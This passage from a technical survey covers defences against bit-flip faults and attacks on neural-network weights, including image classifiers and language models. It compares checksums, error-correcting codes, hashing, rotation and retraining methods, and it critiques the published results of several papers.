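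In the 4-bit example network, the vulnerable weights at input (1, 1) are $w_6$ and $w_8$, which carry the output of $h_2$. If memory holds the output weights neuron by neuron, their order is $w_5, w_7, w_6, w_8$. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the order to $w_6, w_8, w_5, w_7$, so the system can protect the first two weights without needing their addresses. Any proof about the original network still holds once the weights are renamed.

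Gao and colleagues apply this to two versions of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, in which every weight is a single bit. Protecting only the top bits is therefore impossible. They assume a low-voltage memory in which up to 10% of the bits are wrong, and they choose the weights in four steps:

1. They rank the weights within each of the network's 72 matrices. A flip turns a weight from $-\alpha$ into $\alpha$ or back, so it changes the loss by about $2\alpha\,|\partial L/\partial w|$.
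2. A genetic algorithm decides how many of the top-ranked weights to protect in each matrix. It starts with 24 ways of dividing the budget and measures the accuracy of each with 10% of the bits flipped and the protected weights restored. It keeps the best two, mixes and alters the candidates to produce 22 new ones, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds.
3. They reorder the rows and columns so that those with the most critical weights come first. In the attention layers, they also reorder the heads, which are units that compute attention in parallel.
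4. A second genetic algorithm chooses how many leading rows or columns to protect in each matrix.

The genetic algorithm sets the quotas, and the gradient determines which weights fill them. As printed, the algorithm draws one pattern of errors and tests every candidate on it, so the quotas may be partly tuned to that pattern.

The next table shows approximate accuracies at a 10% error rate, assuming that protection works perfectly and covers exactly the selected weights. Activations are the intermediate results that pass between layers. The accuracies under errors combine the losses and gains that Gao and colleagues report.

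| Network | No errors | Errors, no protection | 5% of weights protected | 20% protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryBERT, 4-bit activations | 91% | 66% | 81% | 87% |
| BinaryBERT, 8-bit activations | 91% | 50% | 78% | 87% |
| BIT, 8-bit activations | 90% | 78% | 86% | 90% |

Protecting whole leading rows and columns usually preserves more than 99% of the accuracy that protecting the exact weights would, and 98.3% in the worst case. The loss comes from attention layers, where a few important rows don't end up at the front.

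Protection is weaker in practice because errors also occur in the check data. If each of three copies is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is still wrong 2.8% of the time. Gao and colleagues tested triple storage on the leading rows and columns and compared it with a short Hamming code over the whole network, which takes 75% more memory. With 20% of the weights protected, triple storage beat the Hamming code by 16.8 percentage points on BinaryBERT with 8-bit activations. On BIT, the Hamming code was better in most cases.

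A stronger code with 384 check bits for every 256 data bits did better. With 10% of the weights protected, it matched the full Hamming code on BIT and took 15% extra memory. The Hamming code is a weak baseline at this error rate, though, because it corrects only one flip per seven-bit codeword, and about 15% of codewords would have two or more.

The paper's memory figures for triple storage also need correcting. Its formula gives 20% extra memory for protecting 10% of the weights and 40% for protecting 20%, but the discussion of the results uses 30% and 60%.

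### Two check bits for a whole group

To detect corrupted weights with very little storage, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, add up the 8-bit weights in a group and keep only two bits of the sum $M$:

$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2.$$

The system keeps these bits in on-chip memory, which the researchers assume an attacker cannot alter, and recomputes them as the weights arrive from main memory. Flipping a sign bit changes the sum by 128, so any odd number of sign flips in a group changes $S_B$. Two sign flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which changes $S_A$ but not $S_B$. Two sign flips in opposite directions leave the sum unchanged, so neither bit detects them.

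To stop an attacker from using such pairs, the system uses a secret key to choose which weights to subtract instead of add. Suppose a group contains 85, 12, −30 and 7, with a sum of 74. Flipping the sign bits of 12 and −30 turns them into −116 and 98, and the sum is still 74. If the system subtracts the third weight, the same flips change the sum from 134 to −122, which changes $S_A$. An attacker who doesn't know the key can expect such a pair to go undetected half the time. The system also groups weights that lie far apart in memory and can keep the distance between them secret, so that the attacker doesn't know which weights share a group.

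The two bits mainly detect flips of the sign bit. A flip of the bit worth 64 changes $S_B$ only when the sum crosses a multiple of 128, which happens about half the time. Li and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack 100 times on an 8-bit ResNet-18, with ten flips each time, and RADAR detected an average of about 9.6 of the ten. Of the 1,000 flips, 87 hit a bit other than the sign bit. If RADAR missed half of those, it would detect 95.7% of all the flips, so they probably account for most of the misses.

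With 512 weights per group, the check bits for ResNet-18 take 5.6 kB, and the extra running time was below 1% in a simulation. The classifier with 6.06 million parameters would need about 3 kB to cover every weight, an eightieth of the storage needed for spare copies of 1% of them. Limiting error detection to selected weights would therefore save almost no storage.

### What to do after an alarm

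When RADAR flags a group of weights as corrupted, it sets every weight in the group to zero. Most weights are small, so zero is often closer to the right value than the corrupted value is. Ten bit flips lower ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. Zeroing raises it to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights and to 60.7% with groups of 512. The recovery to above 69% claimed in the abstract is higher than any result in the paper's recovery table.

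Zeroing a group of weights changes the network, so it can break a property that restoring the original weights would preserve. At (−1, 1), the 4-bit network chooses class 2, and the vulnerable weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$. Setting both to zero switches off $h_1$, and the network then chooses class 1. An engineer can test for this in advance by zeroing one group at a time and verifying the property again. With 512 weights per group, the large digit classifier needs about 11,800 verification runs for each input region. Groups that fail this test need spare copies or check bits that allow repair.

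Zeroing the weights or reloading them from disk is at best a temporary fix if a memory cell is stuck or an attacker keeps hammering the same row, so the system should move the weights to another part of memory after repeated alarms.

### When to check a hash

Even if a defence checks a weight just before use, the weight can change in the short gap between the check and the use. RADAR avoids most of this gap because it checks weights that have already reached the processor. ModelShield, the hashing defence from Guo and colleagues, checks each layer after the network has computed its answer but before it releases the answer. A weight that flipped before use is still wrong then, so the check detects it. A flip after use causes a needless but harmless alarm.

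Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot escape detection by flipping the bit back before the check, because a given memory cell can flip in only one direction. They use the same argument to justify keeping the hashes in ordinary memory without a secret key. To make the hash match corrupted weights, an attacker would have to change many of its bits, some from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, but all the cells in a row flip the same way. The argument holds only for an attacker limited to such flips. An attacker using the 2026 methods that gained write access to a computer's whole memory could replace the hash outright, but could also change the program that checks it.

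ModelShield can use xxHash, a fast hash without cryptographic guarantees, because changes to the weights are very unlikely to leave the hash the same by chance. For VGG-11, this cut the check from 164 milliseconds to 22, but the check still doubles the time the model takes to answer.

The rest of the speed-up comes from splitting each layer into chunks. A hash processes its input block by block, so one hash over $n$ blocks takes about $n - 1$ steps in sequence. With $c$ chunks hashed in parallel, followed by a hash of the $c$ results, the time becomes

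$$\left(\frac{n}{c} - 1\right) + (c - 1),$$

which is smallest at $c = \sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 blocks, 100 chunks reduce the wait from 9,999 steps to 198. VGG-11's check then takes 0.37 milliseconds, or 1.8% of the time for an answer. For MobileNetV2 it takes 0.19 of 19.5 milliseconds, which is 1%, although the paper prints 0.10%.

Hashing only the top-ranked layers, as HASHTAG does, could save at most this 1% to 2% on a graphics card, but much more on a processor that must hash the chunks one at a time.

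### SANAI: strong repair for the fragile layers

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, combine selection, strong error correction and hidden check data in one scheme. Two of them also worked on BARE-AI. SANAI works in five steps:

1. **Find the fragile layers.** It flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. It then selects layers, most fragile first, until they contain a chosen share of the weights, usually between 10% and 40%. For attacks on language models, it ranks layers by gradient times weight instead.
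2. **Encode the top bits.** Only the top three or four bits of each selected weight get protection. The strong version uses a BCH code, a family of codes that can correct many errors per codeword. It adds 88 check bits to 48 data bits and corrects up to 12 flips. A lighter version adds 32 check bits to 96 data bits and corrects four.
3. **Shuffle the weights.** A secret key decides which weights share a codeword, so neighbouring weights end up in different ones.
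4. **Hide the check bits.** The check bits replace low-order bits in the layers that were not selected, called carriers. The key scrambles them, so nobody can read them without it.
5. **Repair on reading.** The system recovers the check bits with the key and corrects the top bits of the selected weights before the network uses them.

In the simplest form of step 4, the lowest bit of a carrier weight holds one scrambled check bit, and the weight changes by at most one step. In the experiments, each carrier weight used holds five check bits. This leaves three of its eight bits for the weight's own value and can change that value by up to 16 steps, far more than the half step that Rahaman and colleagues state. They report that accuracy without faults stays the same, which is plausible because the least sensitive layers carry the check bits. But a proof about the original network no longer applies,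 so an engineer has to repeat the analysis on the network with the check bits included.

#### The 48% ceiling

Hidden check bits take no extra memory, but they need room. With three protected bits per weight, the strong code needs 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 check bits for each selected weight, and each carrier weight holds five. If $\rho$ is the share of selected weights, everything fits as long as

$$5.5\,\rho \le 5\,(1-\rho), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho \le \frac{5}{10.5} \approx 48\%.$$

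Protecting more bits per weight lowers the ceiling. It is about 40% with four protected bits, which the tests on language models and most of those on ImageNet use, and about 35% with five. Above the ceiling, SANAI puts the remaining check bits in the protected layers themselves. There is not enough room for the check bits in 4-bit networks, because more layers are fragile at that precision and fewer spare bits are available.

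#### Results after 500 chosen flips

Rahaman and colleagues attacked several networks with 500 flips chosen by gradients. They protected 10% of the weights with the lighter code and compared two ways of forming codewords:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before the attack | Neighbouring weights share a codeword | Shuffled weights share a codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 10.1% | 94.9% |
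| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 35.0% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.1% | 1.2% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 0.9% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.8% | 1.7% | 81.9% |

Without any protection, the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, also falls to 10.1%. The attack concentrates on a few early layers, and when neighbouring weights were grouped together, one codeword received 14 flips. Shuffling the weights spread the same flips so that no codeword had more than three, and the code could correct them all. Shuffling clearly helps, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper reports identical accuracies for the unprotected network and the one with codewords made of neighbouring weights in all four CIFAR settings. One set of results may have been copied from the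 other.

When SANAI protected only 10% of the weights in ResNet-18 on ImageNet, it corrected every codeword, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the remaining flips hit unprotected weights. With 100 flips, accuracy was still 75.4%, and with 250 it was 50.6%. Two compact networks also recovered poorly on CIFAR-10, even with the strong code, with MobileNet-V2 reaching 64% accuracy and EfficientNet-B0 only 10%.

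In language models, whether protection works depends on which layers it covers. Ten sign flips in one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered its score on multiple-choice questions from 71% to 27%. SANAI left that layer out when it protected 10% or 20% of the weights, and the score stayed at 27%. When it protected 30%, it included the layer, and the score returned to exactly 71%. On a smaller model, ranking weights by magnitude left the attacked layer unprotected even with about 40% of the weights selected.

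In a selected layer, the strong code corrects up to 12 errors per codeword. With four protected bits per weight, each codeword contains 12 weights and thus 12 sign bits. The code can therefore correct all the errors from an attack that flips only sign bits, provided the check bits are intact.

#### Do the carriers stay clean?

Most of SANAI's results with random errors assume that faults occur only in the protected layers and never in the carriers, which favours the scheme. In the main result, networks stay within about one percentage point of their normal accuracy with up to 12% of the bits in the protected layers flipped. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, those layers contain 19% of the weights, so only about 2.3% of the network's bits are wrong.

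Rahaman and colleagues consider this realistic for low-voltage memory and Rowhammer. But an engineer with enough reliable memory for the carriers, which make up most of the network, could instead put the fragile layers there and the robust layers in the unreliable memory. The fragile layers would then need no code.

One test was run without the assumption, flipping bits in the carriers at the same rate. If the key also scatters the check bits across the carriers, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 keeps 93.9% accuracy with 6% of the bits flipped and 89.3% with 12% flipped. Accuracy at 12% is 78.8% if the check bits stay in their original order.

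The result at 12% is hard to reconcile with the code's limits. A codeword with 48 data bits and 88 check bits would contain about 16 flips on average, and the code corrects 12, so most codewords should fail. Scattering cannot lower that average, and it makes no difference to independent flips, which are already spread at random. It could help if damage to one carrier spoils several of its five check bits together. If the test flipped the carriers' high bits too, their own values would be badly corrupted.

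Until someone reproduces this result, an engineer should plan for far lower error rates when the carriers share the same faulty memory. At a 6% error rate, each codeword has about eight flips on average, and the code can correct most of them.

### Full coverage without extra storage

*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) showed that SECDED doesn't need extra storage either. The method protects every weight in an 8-bit image classifier, which removes the need to find the vulnerable ones.

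This method relies on most weights being small. In the nine networks examined, at least 99.7% of the weights had an absolute value below 64. The top two bits of any integer from −64 to 63 are equal in 8-bit two's complement. The number 12, for example, is 00001100. One of these two bits is therefore redundant and can hold a check bit. When the system reads the weight, it copies the sign bit back into that position.

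Eight 8-bit weights take up 64 bits. If seven of them are small, they provide seven free bits, enough for a SECDED code over the remaining 57. A large weight may appear only in the eighth position, because otherwise the system would have to store its location. Guan and colleagues therefore retrain the network and, after each step, limit the first seven weights in every block to the range from −64 to 63.

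Retraining restored the original accuracy almost completely. For SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, the first step reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 11.5%, and about four passes through the training data raised it to 57.1%. VGG16 needed 20 passes and ended 0.01 percentage points below its 8-bit accuracy. Most of the other networks needed only a few thousand training steps. The existing error-correction circuit needs some extra wiring but decodes as fast as before.

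Detection can cover the whole network without extra storage too, and without retraining. Hosseini, Liu and colleagues, in *Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)*, divide each layer into groups and change a few weights by 1 so that the two highest and two lowest bits of each group's sum match. For example, a sum of 21 (00010101) becomes 20 (00010100). A flip in a high bit of a weight usually breaks the match. To check a group, the system feeds the layer an input of ones and zeros that makes it output the group's sum, so the check needs no special hardware. They report that the method detected every attack they tried.

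SANAI's hardware checker covers all the weights. It splits them into blocks of 16 and stores 14 check bits in the lowest bits of each block, which can detect any combination of up to four bit flips in the block. In a small test chip design, the checker added 0.41% to the circuit area. It leaves repair to software because correcting errors in hardware would have required a buffer as large as the whole weight file.

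### What selection still saves

Saving storage is therefore a weak reason to protect only selected weights in 8-bit networks that an engineer can retrain. Protecting every weight also avoids the work of computing a list of vulnerable weights and the risk that the list is incomplete. The remaining advantages of selection are stronger repair and less disruption after an alarm.

Guan and colleagues' code corrects one flip per 64 bits. For the network with 6.06 million parameters, which has about 757,500 such codewords, independent flips at random positions would lead to these numbers:

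| Share of bits flipped | Flips in the network | Codewords with more than one flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0047% (the rate measured in GPUThor) | about 2,300 | about 3 |
| 0.1% | about 48,000 | about 1,500 |
| 1% | about 485,000 | about 102,000 |

At the GPUThor rate, a weak code covering the whole network repairs nearly all the flips and usually detects the rest. At a flip rate of 1%, about one codeword in seven has too many flips for this code to repair. SANAI's strong code would almost never fail at that rate, but its check bits take up nearly twice as much space as the data they protect, so they fit only if the code covers just part of the network. Selection then puts the limited check bits where they prevent the most damage. The unprotected weights must tolerate the remaining errors, as they largely do in the binary versions of BERT.

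Networks with 4-bit weights have fewer spare bits, and someone who has only the finished model may be unable to retrain it. Keeping copies of a short list of weights works in both cases and leaves the network unchanged.

A proven list is also useful alongside full detection. Suppose RADAR's two-bit checksums cover every group and detect an error in a group with no listed weights. If the fault budget is one corrupted parameter, the property still holds for the inputs that the proof covers, so a vehicle could keep driving while it reloads the weights in the background. Only errors in groups that contain listed weights would need immediate repair, and reordering the network keeps the number of those groups small.

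## Testing the protection against an attacker who knows the list

An attacker who knows which weights are protected will try to do damage elsewhere, so the acceptance tests should assume that the attacker has the list. The five tests cover, in order, the unlisted weights, a fresh search for damage, several faults at once, the check data, and later changes to the network.

### Verify the unlisted weights again

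The first test applies to a proven list. The engineer loads the network exactly as the device will store it, holds every listed parameter fixed and runs the reachability analysis on each of the others. The test fails if the analysis cannot prove an unlisted parameter safe. Because the same analysis produced the list, a failure probably means someone made a mistake in preparing it, such as using an older version of the weights, leaving out an input region or mixing up the addresses when reordering the neurons.

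An independent check can catch errors in the analysis. The engineer flips each unlisted bit in turn and runs the network on sample inputs from the region. A single wrong decision proves that the list is not sound. In the 4-bit example network, the list {$w_8$} fails at input (1, 1) when the engineer flips the sign bit of $w_6$.

The engineer should also flip bits in the listed weights in the device's real memory. If the system neither repairs a flip nor raises an alarm, the protection may be attached to the wrong address.

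A list of weights and biases leaves out the step sizes, which the device also stores. In the 4-bit network, the output layer has a step size of 1/7. If the device stores this as a floating-point number and its sign bit flips, the second output at (1, 1) changes from −0.14 to 0.14, and the network chooses class 2 although every weight is intact. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites an attack on image classifiers that corrupts such scale factors and defeats defences that protect only critical weight bits. There are far fewer step sizes than weights, so the simplest remedy is to protect them all.

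### Search for damage outside the list

The second test matters most for rankings, which come with no proof. The engineer repeats the damage search with the protected weights excluded. The protection fails if the search can find flips, within the allowed number, that cause more damage than the application can tolerate.

In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of such a search on Mistral-7B-v0.3, a language model with 7 billion weights. Their method picks the layer that most changes the spread of the values passing through it, then tries top-bit flips in that layer's highest-scoring weights. In the first round they protected no weights. In the second they protected the weights found in the first, and in the third they protected the weights found in both earlier rounds. The number of flips needed to break the model rose each time, and they report no failed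 search. For scale, the same method broke an unprotected 4-bit version of this model with 24 flips, and needed at most 16 to ruin text generation in any of the 8-bit models they tested.

The first two rounds therefore probably protected only a few dozen weights, which is very few for a measurable gain. But three rounds are too few to tell whether the number of flips an attacker needs would keep rising or level off. The search also concentrates on one layer, so an attacker who searches the whole model might need fewer flips.

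In *LEAN*, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026) tested a smaller network, an 8-bit ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Their attacker can see the weights, the gradients and the code that protects the weights. Without protection, ten flips reduced accuracy from 95% to 41%, and 25 flips reduced it to 11%, which is close to guessing. With a strong code on the top four bits of the 1% most sensitive weights, accuracy was still 93% after 100 flips but only 26% after 200. Protecting this small share of the weights did not stop the attack, but the attacker needed several times as many flips.

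The search must also target the stated property. Rahaman and Bhunia tried a second attack on the same protected network, to make it mistake one chosen class for another. It succeeded in 93% of cases with 30 flips. An engineer who had measured only overall accuracy would have approved this protection against an attacker limited to 100 flips.

As when choosing the cut-off for a ranking, the engineer should repeat the search with different scores and record the worst result.

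### Allow several faults at once

An analysis of single faults can miss weights that cause harm only when corrupted together, such as $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the 4-bit network. The third test therefore corrupts several unlisted weights at once, up to the number plausible on the hardware. The protection fails if any such combination breaks the property.

Testing every pair may be possible for a small network. The digit classifier with 26,620 parameters and a list of 27 has about 354 million pairs of unlisted parameters. Zhang and colleagues needed 103.6 seconds to analyse all its parameters for one image, or about 4 milliseconds per parameter. A single parameter needs two runs, one for its negative interval and one for its non-negative interval, so a pair needs at least four. At that speed, checking every pair would take about a month on one graphics card, and a wider region of inputs would take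 longer.

In larger networks, the engineer can only sample random combinations of weights and run a search that keeps each harmful flip while looking for the next. If the test finds a harmful combination, protecting one of its weights may be enough to block it, but the engineer then needs to retest the weights still unprotected.

### When flips hit listed and unlisted weights together

Suppose a list is sound for one corrupted parameter, and a burst of flips hits 20 listed weights and one unlisted weight. Error-correcting protection restores the 20 listed weights, leaving only the unlisted one corrupted. The proof covers that case, so the property holds.

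If the protection only detects errors, the network keeps running with 21 wrong weights, a combination the proof does not cover. The property may fail, but the check on the listed weights raises an alarm, and the system can withhold the answer. Reloading the listed weights then returns the network to the case the proof covers.

| Weights hit | Protection that corrects | Protection that only detects |
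|---|---|---|
| Many listed | Property holds after repair | Alarm, and property holds after reloading |
| One unlisted | Property holds | Property holds without an alarm |
| Many listed and one unlisted | Property holds after repair | Alarm, and property holds after reloading the listed weights |
| Two unlisted | No guarantee | No guarantee and possibly no alarm |

The table assumes that the code can repair all the flips, or that the check can detect them, before the network releases its answer. Setting the listed weights to zero after an alarm does not count as reloading them, because the proof assumes they have their original values.

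Errors in unlisted weights can also build up, because nothing checks those weights. To stay within the budget, the system should reload the whole network from reliable storage often enough that two flips between reloads are unlikely.

### Corrupt the check data

The fourth test flips bits in everything the protection relies on, including check bits, hashes, spare copies, addresses and keys. The protection fails if it changes a correct weight or misses a corrupted one without raising an alarm. A false alarm is less serious, although frequent ones could stop the device from doing its job.

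The test should also overload the error-correcting code. Rahaman and Bhunia's code corrects up to 12 flips in a codeword of 127 bits. In their attack results, they assume that no codeword receives more than 12, and they did not simulate the decoder. An engineer who uses such a code should put 13 or more flips into one codeword, including some in the check bits, and see whether the decoder reports an error or makes a wrong repair.

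An attacker can also leave the check data alone and choose flips that the check will miss. Liu and Chen tried this on RADAR, the defence that keeps two bits of a sum for each group of weights. They started with three single-bit flips, each of which ruins a different language model. An attacker who knows the secret key could then keep the checksum unchanged by flipping one more bit in the same group. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two flips raised perplexity from 6 to about 430,000. The key therefore needs at least as much protection as the weights.

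A defence's response to an alarm should be tested separately from its ability to detect errors. Liu and Chen flipped each weight bit in four language models with a probability of 0.03% and counted a perplexity above 100 as a failure. Without any defence, the models failed in 0.1% to 3.4% of trials. With RADAR, they failed in every trial, because it sets every flagged group of weights to zero. Zeroing suits a few targeted flips, but at this error rate more than one in eight groups of 512 weights has an odd number of flipped sign bits, and RADAR flags all of those groups.

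### Recompute the list after every change

Fine-tuning changes the weights, and it can also change the stored bits of weights that barely move. If the largest weight in an 8-bit layer is 1.27, the step size is 0.01, and flipping any weight's sign bit moves that weight by 1.28. If fine-tuning doubles the largest weight, the step size also doubles, and the same flip moves a weight by 2.56. A weight of 0.84 that was stored as 84 is now stored as 42, which has a different bit pattern. Because of these changes, a proof about the old network no longer applies after fine-tuning.

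The last test is to compute the list again and compare it with the old one. The test fails if the new list contains an unprotected weight. The engineer also has to recompute the check data, or the system will treat the new weights as corrupted.

Old lists are still useful as a starting point. Almalky and colleagues searched the same models with four public datasets and found nearly the same weights each time. For Llama-2-13B, some datasets turned up additional weights, but the first two were always the same. They also claim that the locations stay the same after fine-tuning, but they varied the data and test questions and did not fine-tune the models. The earlier comparison of language models with vision models built on them did test changed weights, and most but not all of the harmful locations carried over.

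Changing the number of bits per weight can weaken the protection even more. Rahaman and Bhunia hardened a ResNet-18 and protected the most sensitive 1% of its weights with a code. With 8 bits per weight, the network kept 95% accuracy after 300 flips, but with about 3.3 bits per weight, its accuracy fell to 14% after 100 flips. With so few bits, a single flip can change almost any weight by its full size, so protecting 1% of them is no longer enough.

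### What a published list gives away

BFAVerifier can help an attacker as well as a defender. Each counterexample from its exact stage is effectively a set of instructions for an attack. The attack fails on a device that repairs the listed weights, but it still works on unprotected copies of the same network, and perhaps on models derived from it.

Keeping the list secret offers little protection if the model is public, because an attacker can compute a similar list. Almalky and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't have the deployed model's exact weights and instead searches a public model of the same design. The results with different datasets suggest that such an attacker doesn't need the owner's data.

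An attacker can use a published ranking to see where protection ends and start with the next weights down. There is no such starting point for single faults if the list comes with a proof that every unlisted weight is safe within the stated limits. It makes sense to publish the property, the fault budget, the length of the list and the test results. The exact addresses and counterexamples can be withheld until the devices in use are protected, and the secret keys should never be published.

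### When the list is too long or a test fails

If the test fails, the obvious response is to add the weights it found to the list and run it again. This works if each round finds fewer harmful weights than the last, or if the attacker needs many more flips to do damage. Otherwise the list may grow until protecting it takes more resources than protecting every weight.

Rahaman and Bhunia measured this growth in the normally trained ResNet-18, requiring that 25 chosen flips cause no loss of accuracy. Protecting 12.5%, 15.2%, 16.8% or 19.2% of the weights still left a loss of about half a percentage point. The loss disappeared only at 20%. The check bits then took up 18% as much space as the weights. SECDED needs only 12.5% for the whole network, so a list this long no longer saves storage over SECDED, although it corrects far more flips per codeword.

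Full coverage is the better choice if the hardware produces few flips per codeword. In 8-bit networks that the engineer can retrain, the in-place code described earlier provides full coverage without extra storage. If flips are too frequent for a weak code and the list is too long to protect with a strong one, the remaining option is to change the network so that fewer weights are critical.

### Rotated Robustness: spreading out large inputs

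Rotated Robustness (RoR) is a method for language models that needs no retraining. It grew out of a test in which Liu and Chen flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. The intact model has a perplexity of about 25. In 26 of 500 trials, the flips raised it above 100, which they counted as catastrophic, and the worst trial reached 6,442. They narrowed down the flips in representative catastrophic trials, though not in all 26, and found single bits that could cause the collapse alone.

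Each trial flipped about 200,000 of the model's 680 million weight bits, or 0.03%, and nearly all the flips were harmless. If a single bit caused each of the 26 failures, the model would have about 180 bits that could cause a failure on their own, since at least one of 180 bits would flip in about 5% of trials. A perfect list would therefore be very short, but it would be hard to find in a large model.

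The traced bits all belonged to weights that multiply the same input, number 706 in one layer. This input reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The effect of an error in a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so errors in these weights could do about 30 times as much damage as errors in others in the layer. Liu and Chen found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the dangerous bit belonged to a weight that multiplies the layer's largest input.

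RoR spreads such an input over many positions. If $X$ holds the inputs to a layer and $W$ its weights, a rotation $Q$ leaves the result unchanged:

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W), \qquad QQ^{\top} = I.$$

The rotated weights $Q^{\top}W$ replace the original ones in memory, and the model rotates the inputs while it runs. The rotation combines inputs in pairs, turning $(a, b)$ into

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

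A large input next to a zero, such as (6, 0), becomes (4.24, 4.24). Each further round doubles the number of positions the input is spread over and divides the size at each by $\sqrt{2}$. After 12 rounds, an input of 9.44, the peak value for the dangerous weight in Llama-2-7B, is spread over 4,096 positions with a size of about 0.15 at each. Contributions from several inputs can still add up at one position, so the total there can exceed 0.15.

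To save time, RoR gives small inputs fewer rounds than large ones. Liu and Chen measured the size of each input on sample text beforehand. When they assigned the same rounds to inputs at random, Llama-2-7B collapsed after 100 chosen flips, while the version with rounds assigned by size stayed at its normal perplexity of about 5.

They then attacked eight language models with gradient-based searches of up to 100 flips, starting afresh for each defence. Without protection, the models passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. The table compares RoR with QuaRot, a rotation method designed to make quantisation more accurate:

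| Model | Flips needed with QuaRot | Flips needed with RoR |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 40 | 79 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 43 | more than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80 | 99 |
| Five models with 1 to 14 billion weights | more than 100 | more than 100 |

Rotation helps, but the new method, RoR, beats the existing one, QuaRot, only on the three smallest models. On larger models, its advantage is speed. RoR slows prompt reading by 5% to 14% and the generation of each further piece of text by 0.5% to 10% on an Nvidia H200, while QuaRot slows prompt reading by 14% to 68%. RoR increases storage by 0.1% to 0.6%.

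In random-fault tests on four models, not including OPT-125M, RoR had no failures in 1,000 trials per model. That is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, so the count shows a clear improvement only for Qwen2.5-7B, which failed in 3.4% of trials without protection. The worst perplexities are better evidence, ranging from 6 to 16 with RoR and from 153 to 32,500 without it.

Liu and Chen also report that reproducing the three known single-bit failures in the rotated models takes between 1,906 and 12,197 flips. Breaking a model can take fewer. In OPT-125M, reproducing the original error takes 1,906 flips, but the gradient-based search found a different way to break the model with 79.

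RoR does not cover step sizes, word embeddings, normalisation weights or the data that describes the rotation. The rotation data is a good candidate for selective protection because it is small. A layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs has 4 megabytes of weights but only 12 kilobytes of rotation data, and protecting that data with SECDED would add 1.5 kilobytes.

### LEAN: training for fewer critical weights

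LEAN reduces the number of critical weights through about ten epochs (passes through the training data), either at the end of normal training or as fine-tuning afterwards. Rahaman and Bhunia estimate the damage from a sign flip in an 8-bit weight as

$$d_i = |g_i| \times 128\,s,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for that weight and $s$ is the layer's step size. Training then minimises

$$L + \lambda\,(P_{\text{tail}} + 100\,P_{\text{clip}}),$$

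where $L$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the method. $P_{\text{tail}}$ is the average damage score of the top 1% of weights, and reducing it lowers their gradients. $P_{\text{clip}}$ penalises weights that are larger than 99% of the others in their layer. Shrinking these outliers reduces the step size, and with it the distance that a sign flip moves every weight in the layer.

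In nine image classifiers, LEAN reduced the number of weights above the damage level that originally marked the top 1% by a factor of 5 to 13. Accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. In ResNet-18, the number dropped from 112,000 to 13,000. About four fifths of those 13,000 were in the first convolution and the first group of layers. These small layers have few outliers to shrink, and every input passes through them.

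Rahaman and Bhunia flipped real bits to check whether the damage had fallen along with the score. On average, flipping one of the 100 worst weights in ResNet-18 raised the loss by 0.031 before LEAN and by 0.009 after it. Shrinking the outliers alone lowered the increase from 0.031 to 0.012, which is most of the reduction. Lowering the gradients alone left the real damage unchanged, even at ten times the usual strength, although the number of weights scored as critical fell nearly threefold.

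The next table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 under attack, with the same code on the top 1% of weights in every row. Forget-and-Rewire and WCAT are earlier defences that Rahaman and Bhunia retrained on their own schedule.

| Training method | After 100 flips | After 200 | After 300 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93% | 26% | 17% | 10% |
| Forget-and-Rewire | 95% | 95% | 45% | 12% |
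| WCAT | 95% | 95% | 94% | 75% |
| Shrinking outliers only | 95% | 95% | 77% | 49% |
| Lowering gradients only, ten times the usual strength | 94% | 93% | 91% | 10% |
| LEAN | 95% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

The network in the row for lowering gradients only withstood 300 flips chosen by a gradient-based search, although its worst weights were as harmful as before. The training may have hidden harmful weights from the search without making them safer, so a test should also flip weights that rank low by gradient.

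LEAN's lead over WCAT is less certain than it appears in the table. LEAN kept 94% accuracy after 500 flips in two of three training runs, but in the third its accuracy fell to chance. WCAT was trained only once. Results also vary between runs of normal training. A second ResNet-18 trained normally with the same code kept 93% accuracy after 200 flips, compared with 26% for the one in the table. The paper's text nevertheless describes the normally trained network as broken at 200 flips.

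Under the earlier requirement of no accuracy loss after 25 flips, LEAN reduced the share of weights to protect from 20% to 5.3%, and the check bits from 18% to 4.8% of the weight storage. This 3.7-fold saving depends on the strict requirement. If the application can tolerate a loss of 0.6 percentage points, the normal network needs check bits for at most 12.5% of its weights. LEAN also made the unprotected weights more tolerant of random faults. With 6% of their bits flipped, accuracy was 94% with LEAN and 88% for the normal network, even though LEAN left more weights unprotected.

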